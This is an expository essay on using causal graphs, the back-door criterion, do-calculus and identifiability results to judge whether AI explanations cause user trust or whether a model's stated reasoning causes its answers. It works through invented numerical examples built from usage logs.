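# Identifying the causal effect of model explanations on human trust and on model outputs

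## Causal graphs, explanations and trust

In artificial intelligence (AI), an explanation is a text or display meant to show a person how a model reached an output. People often claim that an explanation made users trust a model, or that the reasons a model wrote out produced its answer. Both claims are causal because they imply that a different explanation, or none, would have changed the users' trust or the model's answer. Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies when data can support such claims. One of its main tools is the causal graph, a diagram in which points represent variables and arrows represent causal effects.

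Each claim can be drawn as a causal graph with a single arrow: explanation → trust, and stated reasoning → answer. These graphs omit causes that the two variables may share. Suppose a company finds that users who open explanations report more trust than users who do not. Enthusiasm for the technology may lead people both to open explanations and to trust the model, which would produce this association even if the explanations had no effect. Similarly, something in the model's internal computation may fix the answer early and also shape the reasoning the model writes before giving it. If U is an unobserved shared cause (also called an "unobserved confounder"), each graph gains two arrows: explanation ← U → trust, and stated reasoning ← U → answer. The association alone does not show whether the original arrow also belongs in the graph.

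### Stated reasoning and faithfulness

Explanations take many forms, including heatmaps over the words of a document and similar cases from the training data. Language models have made stated reasoning common too, where a model writes out reasons for an answer. When this text comes before the answer, it is called a chain of thought. A language model generates its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so a chain of thought is one of the inputs to the answer and could well affect it. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have produced that answer, however well it fits. It can still affect a user's trust or a later answer in the same conversation.

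Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Take a model that screens loan applications and turns one down because of the applicant's postcode. A text that cites the postcode is faithful. A text that cites low income is not, even if the income really is low and the refusal was sensible. (Researchers who infer causal graphs from data use "faithfulness" in an unrelated technical sense.)

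An explanation can be faithful without having a causal effect on the model's answer, and vice versa. A post-hoc explanation may correctly describe the basis for an answer even though the explanation played no part in producing it. A chain of thought may influence the answer but omit what influenced the chain of thought itself, such as a hint in the user's question.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

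*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) treats trust and reliance as separate outcomes, because a user can say they trust a model and ignore its advice, or follow the advice without much trust. (XAI is explainable AI, the field that builds and tests explanations.) Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people; one common questionnaire has 12 items, whose scores are added up or averaged. Reliance is behaviour, which an observer can record directly. One measure of it, "weight of advice", is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's. If someone values a flat at 200,000, sees the model's estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000, they have moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

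Experimenters have used the word "trust" for both an attitude towards a system and the behaviour of relying on it. Scharowski and colleagues contrast an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews with one by Cheng and co-workers on a university admissions algorithm. Lai and Tan defined trust as the share of cases in which people went along with the machine's prediction, and explanations raised it. Cheng's group measured trust with a survey scale, and the explanation interface made no difference to the scores. The results seem to conflict, but they could equally be compatible, with the first about reliance and the second about trust. Trust and reliance are only loosely linked. In an older study by Dzindolet and co-workers, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of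 the task also affect reliance, so a causal graph needs arrows from them to reliance as well as the one from trust.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) gives a causal definition of when trust in a model is deserved. A user trusts a model to keep some "contract", for example to predict correctly, and the model is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it, which means that changing the model's capability could change the trust. For example, a large development budget tends to buy both a polished interface and an accurate model, so the two go together although neither causes the other. A user who trusts the model because of its polish would trust it just as much if it became less accurate, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Trust that comes from the model's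 performance is warranted because it should fall when the performance falls.

Under the definition, we can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, improving or handicapping the model, and measuring it again. Jacovi and colleagues add that trust exists only where the user stands to lose something, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Even if an explanation does raise trust, the added trust is unwarranted if the explanation would raise it by the same amount whether the model was good or bad.

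### Which paths carry association

The graphs are directed and acyclic, meaning that every edge is an arrow and no path along the arrows returns to its start. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that the missing arrows encode the assumptions, since omitting an arrow asserts that there is no effect, while drawing one only allows for an effect whose size must be estimated from data. A graph of the trust claim without U therefore makes the strong assumption that nothing unrecorded influences both explanation and trust.

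A path is any sequence of edges between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether it carries association depends on the variables along it. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect, as in explanation → understanding → trust. This path carries causal association. Comparing only users with equal understanding blocks the path and leaves out the part of the effect that goes through understanding. In explanation ← enthusiasm → trust, enthusiasm is a common cause of the other two variables. This path also carries association, but none of it is an effect of the explanation, and comparing users with equal enthusiasm removes it.

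Conditioning on a common effect, or collider, can create an association rather than remove one. Suppose that reading explanations and trusting the model each make people more likely to keep their subscription (explanation → subscription ← trust). This path carries no association unless the analyst conditions on subscription, for example by surveying only current subscribers. A subscriber who never reads explanations probably stayed for some other reason, and trust is a likely one. Reading and trust are therefore negatively associated among subscribers, even though neither causes the other. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. If we know that at least one coin landed tails, learning that one shows heads tells us that the other shows tails. Analysing only the cases that meet some condition is called selection, and it creates this kind of misleading association whenever the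 condition is a common effect or a consequence of one.

A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path runs through a mediator or common cause that is in Z, or through a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. A variable's descendants are those reached by following the arrows from it. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent among cases that have the same values for Z.

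### Setting a variable and observing it

A causal graph also encodes what would happen if somebody intervened. Each variable in the graph has an equation. In the trust graph with U, the explanation is X = f(U, e₁) and trust is Y = g(X, U, e₂), where e₁ and e₂ represent all other influences and f and g can be any functions. The operation do(x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes every arrow into X from the graph.

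P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where X happened to be x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if X were set to x for everyone. The two can differ. Users who happened to open an explanation are disproportionately enthusiasts, so P(trust | opened) mixes the effect of opening with the effect of being an enthusiast. P(trust | do(opened)) is the probability of trust if every user opened the explanation, with enthusiasts making up their usual share of the population. The distribution of the observed variables does not by itself determine how that distribution would change under an intervention. Pearl argues that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some causal assumption that the same data cannot test.

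Two assumptions built into do(x) should be checked when X is an explanation. The first is that intervening on X leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that real systems can violate this assumption, for instance when a treatment alters how people report the outcome. An explanation might do this by changing what users understand a question about "trust" to mean. The second assumption is that the treatment is well defined. Wang and colleagues cite obesity as a cause of heart disease as a classic failure. "Having an explanation" is open to a similar complaint, since explanations vary in length, content and tone, and their effects may vary accordingly.

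### The back-door criterion

Sometimes observed data do yield P(y | do(x)). A back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X, like explanation ← enthusiasm → trust. A set of recorded variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

When it does, the effect follows from the adjustment formula:

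P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula takes the proportion of cases with outcome y among those with X = x and Z = z, then averages it over the values of z, weighting each value by its share of the whole population. The formula also requires positivity, which means that each value of X has a nonzero probability in every group that Z defines. Without positivity, there are no data from which to estimate some P(y | x, z).

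In an invented example with 1,000 users, Z is prior experience with AI models, X is whether the user opened the explanation, and Y is whether the user reported trust. Experience affects both opening and trust, and we assume nothing else affects both.

| Experience | Explanation | Users | Reported trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Opened | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| High | Not opened | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
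| Low | Opened | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Low | Not opened | 400 | 120 | 0.30 |

Of the 500 users who opened the explanation, 360 reported trust, so P(trust | opened) = 0.72. Of the 500 who did not open it, 190 reported trust, so P(trust | not opened) = 0.38. The raw gap is 34 percentage points.

For the adjusted figures, each level of experience has weight 0.5, because half of all users are at each level:

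P(trust | do(opened)) = 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.60

P(trust | do(not opened)) = 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.50

The effect is 10 points. The other 24 points of the raw gap come from differences in who opened explanations. The raw figure for openers uses the same two shares as the adjusted figure, 0.80 and 0.40, but weights them by the make-up of the openers, who were four-fifths experienced, giving 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.72. Adjustment only replaces the make-up of the openers, P(z | x), with that of the whole population, P(z). If no inexperienced user had ever opened an explanation, the 0.40 would be missing and positivity would fail. We could then calculate the population average only by guessing what those users would have reported if they had opened one.

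If the analyst has recorded all the direct causes of X, adjusting for them is enough, though smaller or different sets may also work. Adjusting for every available variable can introduce bias, even if all of them precede X. Suppose curiosity makes users open explanations and file support tickets, while bad experiences with software make them file tickets and distrust the model. The number of past tickets is then a collider between curiosity and bad experiences. It blocks the path between opening explanations and trust unless the analyst adjusts for it, which opens the path and creates an association between the two.

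The method worked in the table because the company had recorded experience. Without that column, the company could not have gotten from the 34 points to the 10. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) states the general limit that the back-door criterion fails when cause and effect share an unobserved cause. For some graphs, the effect can still be identified another way, while for others this has been proved impossible.

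### Identification and estimation

The estimand is the exact quantity that a claim is about, such as P(trust | do(opened)) − P(trust | do(not opened)). It is identifiable if the assumed graph and the distribution of the observed data determine its value. Under Pearl's definition, any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and generate the same observed distribution must give the same value for the estimand. If two such models give different values, no procedure can recover the answer from those data and assumptions, because both models fit equally well.

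Estimation is the later step of computing a number from a finite sample, by regression, matching, weighting or another method. A larger sample improves estimation but not identification. With ten million users and no record of their experience, the company in the example would only estimate the 34 points more precisely. Better statistical technique does not solve the identification problem either. One popular method compares users who had equal probabilities of opening the explanation given their recorded traits (their propensity scores). Pearl stresses that such methods only estimate the right-hand side of the adjustment formula efficiently, and cannot be expected to reduce bias if the recorded traits fail the back-door criterion.

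### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl and others describe three levels of causal questions as rungs of a ladder. Questions of association concern P(y | x), such as whether users who open explanations report more trust. Questions of intervention concern P(y | do(x)), such as whether trust would rise if everybody opened them. Counterfactual questions concern a case that has already happened, such as whether a particular user who opened the explanation and trusts the model would have trusted it if she had not opened the explanation.

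The two upper levels can give different answers. Wang and colleagues borrow the example of a bet that pays $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss. Suppose you guess heads and lose. Intervening to guess heads rather than tails has no effect on average winnings, but given that you guessed heads and lost, you would have won $10,000 by guessing tails.

Even a perfect randomized experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose an experiment shows only that 60 of every 100 users trust the model with an explanation and 50 of every 100 trust it without one. The explanation might lead 10 more users in every 100 to trust the model and cause none to lose trust. Or it might gain the trust of all 50 who would otherwise have withheld it and lose the trust of 40 who would otherwise have given it. Since both possibilities match the observed rates, the share of users who trust the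 model because of the explanation, among those who saw it and trust the model, could be anywhere from one in six to five in six.

The claim that explanations affect trust is usually about users in general, which makes it interventional. The claim that a model's reasoning affects its output is often about a single answer ("it refused the loan because of the step about income"), in which case it is counterfactual. An experimenter with full control of a model can rerun it on the same question, with the same weights and random numbers, and change only the text of the reasoning. Experimenters can't do the same with users, because they can't observe the same user, unchanged, both with and without an explanation.

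## Why a shared unobserved cause can hide an effect

Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, give the definition of identifiability an exact form by comparing pairs of models. Let G be the graph and v the values of all the observed variables. The effect of X on Y is identifiable from G if any two models that have the graph G and satisfy

P₁(v) = P₂(v) > 0 for every v

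also satisfy

P₁(y | do(x)) = P₂(y | do(x)) for every x and y.

A "model" here means the graph together with all its probabilities, including those that involve unobserved variables. The data reveal only P(v).

The definition needs the "> 0" condition, which is a strict form of positivity. In *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022) describe two binary causes that always take the same value because one unobserved coin toss sets both. Standard methods classify the joint effect of these causes as identifiable, but they construct two models that produce the same observed data and predict different outcomes if the two causes were set to different values. An interface that always shows a confidence score alongside written reasons has the same problem because its logs contain no users who saw one without the other.

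### The bow graph

The simplest graph that fails the test has two observed variables, reading the explanation (E) and trusting the model (T), with an arrow E → T and an unobserved cause of both. The unobserved cause can be drawn as a double-headed arc, E ↔ T. The arc over the arrow looks like a bow, so this is called a bow graph.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that half of a model's users read the explanation, and that 80% of readers and 40% of non-readers trust the model. The data then consist of four shares:

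| | Trust the model | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the explanation (E = 1) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Did not read it (E = 0) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In model A, users read or skip the explanation for reasons unrelated to trust, and reading raises the probability of trust from 0.4 to 0.8. The entire observed gap of 0.4 is therefore the effect of reading.

In model B, half of the users are enthusiasts. All of the enthusiasts read the explanation and nobody else does. Enthusiasts trust the model with probability 0.8 and other users with probability 0.4, whether or not they read the explanation. If everybody had to read it, the share who trust the model would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If nobody could read it, the share would also be 0.6, so the effect is 0.

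Both models generate exactly the table above. Both also fit the graph, because an arrow or an arc permits an influence without requiring one. The effect of E on T is therefore not identifiable.

These are two extreme cases from a large family. Let a be the share of non-readers who would trust the model if they read the explanation, and b the share of readers who would trust it if they had not. Then

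P(T = 1 | do(E = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × a

P(T = 1 | do(E = 0)) = 0.5 × b + 0.5 × 0.4

and the effect is 0.2 + (a − b)/2. Model A has a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, while model B has them the other way round. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the effect is −0.1, which means that reading lowers trust even though readers trust the model twice as often as non-readers.

More data would not help, because even exact values of the four shares do not determine a or b. Failing to identify the effect is also not evidence that explanations have no effect, since model A may well be the true one. The data do put bounds on the effect, because a and b must lie between 0 and 1, but those bounds allow both positive and negative effects.

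Unobserved shared causes are common in practice. *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Lee, Ajaykumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that wants to know whether a feature of its household robot increases engagement. Owners can turn on the feature to make the robot follow them from room to room. Those who already trust robots may be more likely to turn it on, and more likely to engage with the robot with or without it. Here trust is the shared cause rather than the outcome. The company could survey owners about their trust, but survey answers are a noisy measure, so adjusting for them can leave some of the confounding in place.

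### Which arcs matter

Larger graphs can contain many arcs, and most of them may be harmless. Tian and Pearl show that when X is a single variable, its effect on all the other observed variables jointly is identifiable if and only if no path made only of arcs connects X to one of its children. (A child of X is a variable that an arrow from X points to.) The bow fails this condition because the arc E ↔ T connects E to its child T.

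The proof shows why children matter. Tian and Pearl sort the observed variables into groups, with two variables in the same group whenever a path of arcs connects them. They call each group a c-component, short for "confounded component". The joint distribution is a product with one factor for each group, and the data determine every one of these factors no matter how many arcs there are. Setting X deletes a single term, the probability of X given its causes, from the factor for X's group. If none of X's children are in that group, the value of X appears nowhere else in the factor. Summing the factor over all values of X then deletes exactly the right term, because the probabilities of those values add up to 1. Writing Q for the factor, this gives

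P(all other variables | do(x)) = [P(v) / Q] × Σ_x Q

If no arc touches X, this amounts to adjusting for the direct causes of X. If one of X's children is in the group, the value of X also appears in the child's term, so the sum averages over the value that the intervention should hold fixed. In the bow, Q is the entire distribution P(e, t), so the formula would return P(t) for both values of E and always give an effect of zero, even if model A were true.

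Most claims concern one outcome. For these, Tian and Pearl first keep only the outcome and its ancestors, the variables from which a sequence of arrows leads to the outcome. The effect of X is identifiable if no path of arcs connects X to any of X's children in the remaining graph.

In the earlier example of support tickets, if neither curiosity nor bad experience with software is recorded, the graph is reading → trust with the arcs reading ↔ tickets ↔ trust. The arcs connect reading to its child, trust, so the joint effect of reading on tickets and trust is not identifiable. But tickets have no effect on trust in this graph, so for the effect on trust alone, we can discard tickets along with both arcs and compare readers with non-readers without adjustment.

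Now suppose that filing a ticket is annoying and lowers trust. The new arrow tickets → trust makes tickets an ancestor of trust, so we have to keep them and their arcs. Ignoring tickets leaves the path reading ↔ tickets → trust open. Adjusting for tickets blocks that path but opens reading ↔ tickets ↔ trust, because tickets are a collider on it. The effect of reading on trust is no longer identifiable.

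The same condition applies to a model's stated reasoning. Recording the user's question removes one unobserved common cause of the reasoning and the answer, but the arc between them remains in the causal diagram if something unrecorded in the model's computation also affects both.

### The three rules of do-calculus

The condition for a single outcome is sufficient but not necessary. Tian and Pearl note that it misses some identifiable effects, which a more general method can find. Do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), with the aim of reaching an expression that contains only observed probabilities. Each rule comes with a check on the graph. In words, and allowing for other interventions that are already in place:

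1. We may add or drop an observation if it is irrelevant to the outcome, given everything else we have set or observed.
2. We may replace setting a variable with observing it if, once we delete the arrows out of that variable, nothing unblocked connects it to the outcome.
3. We may add or drop an intervention if it has no effect on the outcome, given everything else we have set or observed.

Rule 2 generalizes the back-door idea, since deleting the arrows out of a variable leaves only its back-door paths. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) points out that rule 1 is redundant, because if an observation is irrelevant, rule 2 lets us turn it into an intervention and rule 3 lets us drop the intervention.

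Another version of the ticket example illustrates the rules. Suppose the company emails some users a link to the explanation, choosing them partly by how many tickets they have filed. The link affects trust only by getting people to read, and tickets affect reading and trust only through the link. The graph is tickets → link → reading → trust, again with the arcs reading ↔ tickets ↔ trust.

No adjustment works here. The path reading ← link ← tickets ↔ trust stays open unless the analyst adjusts for the link or for tickets. Adjusting for tickets opens the path reading ↔ tickets ↔ trust, and so does adjusting for the link, because the link is a descendant of tickets. The Tian–Pearl condition fails too. Do-calculus nevertheless finds the effect. With k for tickets, l for the link, e for reading and t for trust:

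P(t | do(e)) = P(t | do(e), do(l))

by rule 3, because the link makes no difference to trust once reading is fixed. Next,

P(t | do(e), do(l)) = P(t | e, do(l))

by rule 2. When the company no longer chooses who gets the link on the basis of tickets, the only back-door path from reading to trust runs through tickets as a collider, which blocks it. The right-hand side equals P(e, t | do(l)) / P(e | do(l)) by the definition of conditional probability. Adjusting for tickets is a valid way to find the effects of the link, so the final result is

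P(t | do(e)) = Σ_k P(e, t | l, k) P(k) / Σ_k P(e | l, k) P(k)

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the company's records. Since l does not appear on the left-hand side, the formula must give the same value for users who received the link and users who did not. If the two values differ by more than chance would explain, the graph is wrong.

### Hedges and completeness

An analyst who can't find a derivation like this one may not have looked hard enough. Pearl conjectured that the three rules are complete, meaning that they can derive every identifiable effect. Shpitser and Pearl proved this in 2006 in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, and Huang and Valtorta proved it independently the same year, in a paper whose online copy is from 2012. So if no sequence of rules removes the do from P(y | do(x)), two models exist that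 fit the graph and match the data but give different values for the effect. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, extend the result to effects within a subgroup, such as the effect of reading among users who filed a ticket.

The rules don't include an order in which to apply them. The ID algorithm of Shpitser and Pearl solves this by breaking the graph into groups joined by arcs, much as Tian and Pearl do, and working through them recursively. It returns a formula if the effect is identifiable and reports failure otherwise. *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) describes the algorithm's correctness as well established and confirms that it reaches a decision in polynomial time, so checking even a large graph is practical.

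Whenever the algorithm fails, the graph contains a structure called a hedge. A hedge for the effect of X on Y is a pair of sets of observed variables, a larger set F and a smaller set F′ inside it, such that:

1. X is in F but not in F′.
2. Within each set, paths of arcs connect all the members.
3. F′ contains a group of variables R, the roots, that every member of F can reach by following arrows without leaving F, and every member of F′ without leaving F′.
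4. Arrows lead from every root to Y without passing through X, or the root is Y itself.

In the bow, F is {reading, trust}, F′ is {trust}, and trust is the only root. When filing a ticket lowers trust, F is {reading, tickets, trust} and F′ is {tickets, trust}, again with trust as the root. In the example with the emailed link, these last two sets do not form a hedge. Tickets lead to trust only through the link, and the link cannot belong to either set because no arc connects it to anything. Tickets would therefore have to be a root, but condition 4 rules this out because every route from tickets to trust passes through reading.

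One corollary in the original paper wrongly treated an effect as identifiable only if there was also no hedge for any smaller version of the question, such as one that sets fewer variables. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) reports a counterexample in which the effect of setting two variables together is identifiable but the effect of setting one of them alone is not. Our example becomes a case of this kind if the emailed link also affects trust directly, perhaps because users appreciate the attention. The records then identify what would happen if the company both controlled who got the link and made them read the explanation, but they no longer identify the effect of reading alone. The algorithm itself was correct, and the corrected result is that it fails if and only if there is a hedge for the exact effect in question.

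### What can restore identification

A hedge also shows where more information would help. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the bow and describes two ways to make the effect identifiable. A researcher can measure the common causes behind the arc and adjust for them, or measure the mediators along the arrow, which permits front-door identification. Either way, the newly measured variable must not share unobserved causes with the others. A question about enthusiasm therefore makes the effect identifiable only if it captures everything that influences both reading and trust.

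Väänänen and colleagues then checked all of the more than 469 million unidentifiable cases with two to six observed variables in which every variable is an ancestor of the outcome. They counted how often measuring the mediator on a single arrow or the common cause behind a single arc would make the effect identifiable. This was enough in all cases with two variables, 80.7% of those with four and 55.2% of those with six. Of the six-variable cases, 31.0% could be solved only by measuring mediators and 9.1% only by measuring common causes, so researchers who look only for confounders would miss many of the available solutions. Väänänen and colleagues gave every possible graph equal weight and assumed that the right variable can be measured, so the percentages are not estimates of how often this would work in real studies.

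Some graphs need more than one extra measurement before an effect can be identified. Suppose that reading affects reliance both directly and through trust. Enthusiasm influences reading and trust, while spare time influences reading and reliance. If neither is recorded, separate arcs connect reading to each of its two children, trust and reliance. Väänänen and colleagues prove that no single measurement of this kind can then make the effect of reading on reliance identifiable.

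Assuming a particular form for the equations can also make effects identifiable again. All the conditions above allow a variable to depend on its causes in any way. *A Graphical Criterion for the Identification of Causal Effects in Linear Models* (Brito and Pearl, 2002) assumes that every effect is linear, and gives a condition under which the covariances of the observed variables determine all the effects even though some causes are unobserved.

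Assuming linearity is not enough to identify the effect of reading an explanation (E) on trust (T) in the bow graph, where an unobserved cause affects both. If T = βE + U, where U is unobserved and correlated with E, then regressing trust on reading gives a slope of β + Cov(E, U)/Var(E). The data determine this sum but not β. An instrument, such as a randomly timed reminder that affects trust only by getting users to read, would separate the two terms. Without linearity or a similar assumption, an instrument generally yields only bounds on the effect. But if linearity is assumed and the relationship is not linear, the estimate may be wrong however large the sample is.

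### Whether the condition forbids everything

A sceptic could always imagine a shared unobserved cause for any two variables in any graph, add an arc between them, and declare every effect unidentifiable. That would make the condition useless.

I think the sceptic is right about a log that contains only reading and trust, because the four shares can't rule out the arc and enthusiasm is a very plausible reason to draw it. But the objection overstates the harm an arbitrary unobserved cause can do. Suppose reading affects trust, trust affects reliance, and an unrecorded mood influences both trust and reliance. The mood adds an arc between trust and reliance, but we can still identify the effect of reading on either of them because no arc touches reading. Unobserved causes block identification only if they form a hedge, which for a single cause X always includes a path of arcs from X to one of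 its children.

Leaving an arc out of the graph is an assumption that whoever makes the causal claim has to defend. Tian and Pearl presuppose that researchers know enough about the subject to decide which unobserved causes they can exclude. A documented rule showing that the software used only recorded variables to decide who saw an explanation is a much stronger defence than "we could not think of anything". Sometimes the data can also contradict a graph, as they would if the two groups in the email example gave different answers.

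Researchers can also remove arcs by changing how the data are generated. In a laboratory, an experimenter might toss a coin to decide which participants read an explanation, and make sure that they comply. Enthusiasm would then still influence trust, but not who reads the explanation. Lee and colleagues draw randomized experiments with an arc from participants' unobserved traits to the outcome and no arcs into the treatment. Researchers could also use the experiment to distinguish between models A and B, which they could not do with the usage data. If model A is true, about 80% of the participants assigned to read will trust the model being explained, compared with 40% of the others. If model B is true, the figure will be about 60% in both groups.

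## Estimating the effect on trust from usage records

Companies that run AI models usually have usage logs rather than data from randomized experiments. For example, a service might put a panel with the model's reasoning beside each answer and keep it closed until the user clicks on it. The log records who opened the panel, who then accepted the answer and who rated it, and the company wants to know whether reading the reasoning makes people trust the model. Accepting an answer is a sign of reliance rather than trust. A rating is closer to a measure of trust, although some users will be rating the speed or the tone.

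A log that counts how often users open an explanation panel also overstates how often they read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out, first on their own and then with an AI suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction as an attention test, and 87% of those who took the test missed it. Spillner and colleagues considered the test a poor measure of effort, because participants who answered quickly were at least as accurate as those who took their time, but it did show that most people were not reading every explanation in detail. Time on screen and scrolling are better evidence of reading, and the examples below assume that the service records both.

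### What affects both reading and trust

At least five things could plausibly influence both whether a user reads the reasoning and whether they trust the model afterwards.

| Cause | Why it may affect reading | Why it may affect trust | What the service can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior trust | Sceptics check the reasons, and enthusiasts enjoy them | Attitudes persist | A survey before first use, with some error |
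| Expertise | Experts can follow the reasoning | Experts notice mistakes | Job title, or a short test |
| Stakes | People check more when errors are costly | Costly errors make people cautious | The type of task, but rarely what depends on it |
| Question difficulty | Hard questions invite checking | Users are less sure that the answer is right | The question, and the model's error rate on similar ones |
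| Accuracy of the answer | Odd answers prompt a check | Users notice some of the errors | Only cases where the right answer comes out later |

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) provides some evidence for these arrows. In its experiment on explanations, participants with a greater general propensity to trust scored higher on most measures of understanding, trust and reliance, and participants with a background in machine learning had higher trust.

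Spillner and colleagues' data suggest that prior agreement with the model is another shared cause. When the AI's suggestion matched their first choice, participants took only about half as long over their final decision and almost never changed their choice. In a log, the users who read explanations would then disproportionately be those who disagreed with the answer and so were less likely to accept it. Reading could appear to lower acceptance even if it had no effect. Enthusiasm has the opposite effect on the association, so the company can't assume that its raw figure is too high. The service could record prior opinions by asking users for their own answer first, although this would change the product.

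If the service recorded all of these causes and nothing else affected both reading and trust, the adjustment formula would give the effect. Some of the records could arrive late. The company may not learn that an answer was wrong until weeks later, but the answer was already wrong when the user opened the panel, so reading can't have changed its accuracy. If even one cause is unrecorded, an arc between reading and trust remains, and the effect is in general not identifiable.

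Recording a cause does not help if it completely determines who sees an explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment with a condition in which users saw a supporting explanation only when their trust was 4 or lower on a ten-point scale. The experiment also assigned users to other conditions, which provided a comparison. If a company applied this rule to everybody, every distrustful user would see an explanation and no trusting user would, so positivity would fail completely. The company could still compare users just below the threshold with users just above it if it assumed that the two groups were otherwise alike, but this would only give the effect for users with trust near the threshold.

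### Trust measured after reading

Suppose the company never surveyed prior trust but does ask users at the end of each session how much they trust the model. Adjusting for this answer instead would be an error, because trust at the end of the session is a descendant of reading, and the back-door criterion excludes descendants of the treatment.

An invented example shows how badly this can distort the estimate. Half of the users are enthusiasts, and a coin toss decides who reads the reasoning, so nothing confounds the comparison between those who read it and those who don't. Users trust the model if they have read the reasoning or are enthusiasts. They accept an answer with probability 0.2, plus 0.3 if they trust the model, plus another 0.3 if they are enthusiasts.

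All readers trust the model, and on average they accept 65% of answers. Non-readers accept 50%, so reading raises acceptance by 15 points. Among users who trust the model, readers still accept 65%, but the non-readers are all enthusiasts, who accept 80%, so reading seems to lower acceptance by 15 points. Adjusting for trust removes the increase in acceptance that reading produces through trust. It also creates an association between reading and enthusiasm, because both increase trust.

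When people use a service repeatedly, whether to adjust for trust depends on causal order. Trust on Monday evening is an effect of reading an explanation on Monday and may affect whether the user reads one on Tuesday. An analyst should therefore adjust for it when estimating the effect of Tuesday's reading, but not when estimating the effect of Monday's. Lee and colleagues treat repeated opt-ins like these as a separate, longitudinal problem because the treatment and the user's state affect each other.

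Researchers sometimes adjust for trust on purpose. *Missing Pieces* (2024), which followed gig drivers as they used an AI decision aid, included the driver's trust score in its model of reliance to isolate the effect of perceived accuracy "independent of trust". That is a reasonable aim, but the estimate leaves out any effect that perceived accuracy has by changing trust. It is also biased if something unrecorded, such as a bad week at work, affects both trust and reliance.

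### When only some users leave ratings

Most people never rate an answer. If reading the explanation and trust both affect who gives a rating, then rating is a collider, and we condition on it when we analyse only the rated answers.

In the two-model example, half of the users read the explanation, and 80% of readers and 40% of non-readers trust the model. Suppose that 10% of readers leave a rating, whether or not they trust the model. Suppose also that 12% of non-readers who trust the model leave a rating, but only 2% of those who don't trust it do, because most of them close the window instead.

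| | Share of users | Rate the answer | Share who do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, trust | 0.40 | 10% | 0.040 |
| Read, do not trust | 0.10 | 10% | 0.010 |
| Did not read, trust | 0.20 | 12% | 0.024 |
| Did not read, do not trust | 0.30 | 2% | 0.006 |

Among users who left ratings, 80% of readers (0.040 out of 0.050) and 80% of non-readers (0.024 out of 0.030) trust the model, so the 40-point gap disappears. Other rating habits could instead enlarge or reverse the gap.

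Ratings alone may not give the company even the association between reading explanations and trust, let alone the effect. Nine in ten readers left no rating, so the share of readers who trust the model could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the non-raters do, to 98%, if all of them do. The company could weight the ratings to make up for the missing ones, but this works only if it has recorded whatever makes trusting users more or less likely than distrustful users to leave a rating. Surveying a random sample of all users, and following up with those who don't reply, would be better.

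Acceptance avoids the problem because the log records it for every user, but it can be a poor stand-in for trust. In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants used a language model through two interfaces, one of which broke the model's answers into claims and showed the evidence for each. They reported significantly lower trust in the model with that interface (a medium-sized difference, d = 0.44), but their reliance did not change significantly, so a company that logged only reliance would have missed the drop in trust.

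### Bounds without further assumptions

From here on, suppose the company knows every user's trust. This removes the selection problem and leaves only the problem of the shared unobserved cause. The figures still come from the two-model example, and they and all the numbers derived from them are illustrative.

The data leave two shares unknown: how many non-readers would trust the model if they read, and how many readers would if they had not. Setting each share to its limits of 0 and 1 shows that

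P(trust | do(read)) lies between 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

P(trust | do(not read)) lies between 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7

The effect is smallest when the first quantity is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum, which gives 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. It is largest when the first is at its maximum and the second is at its minimum, which gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

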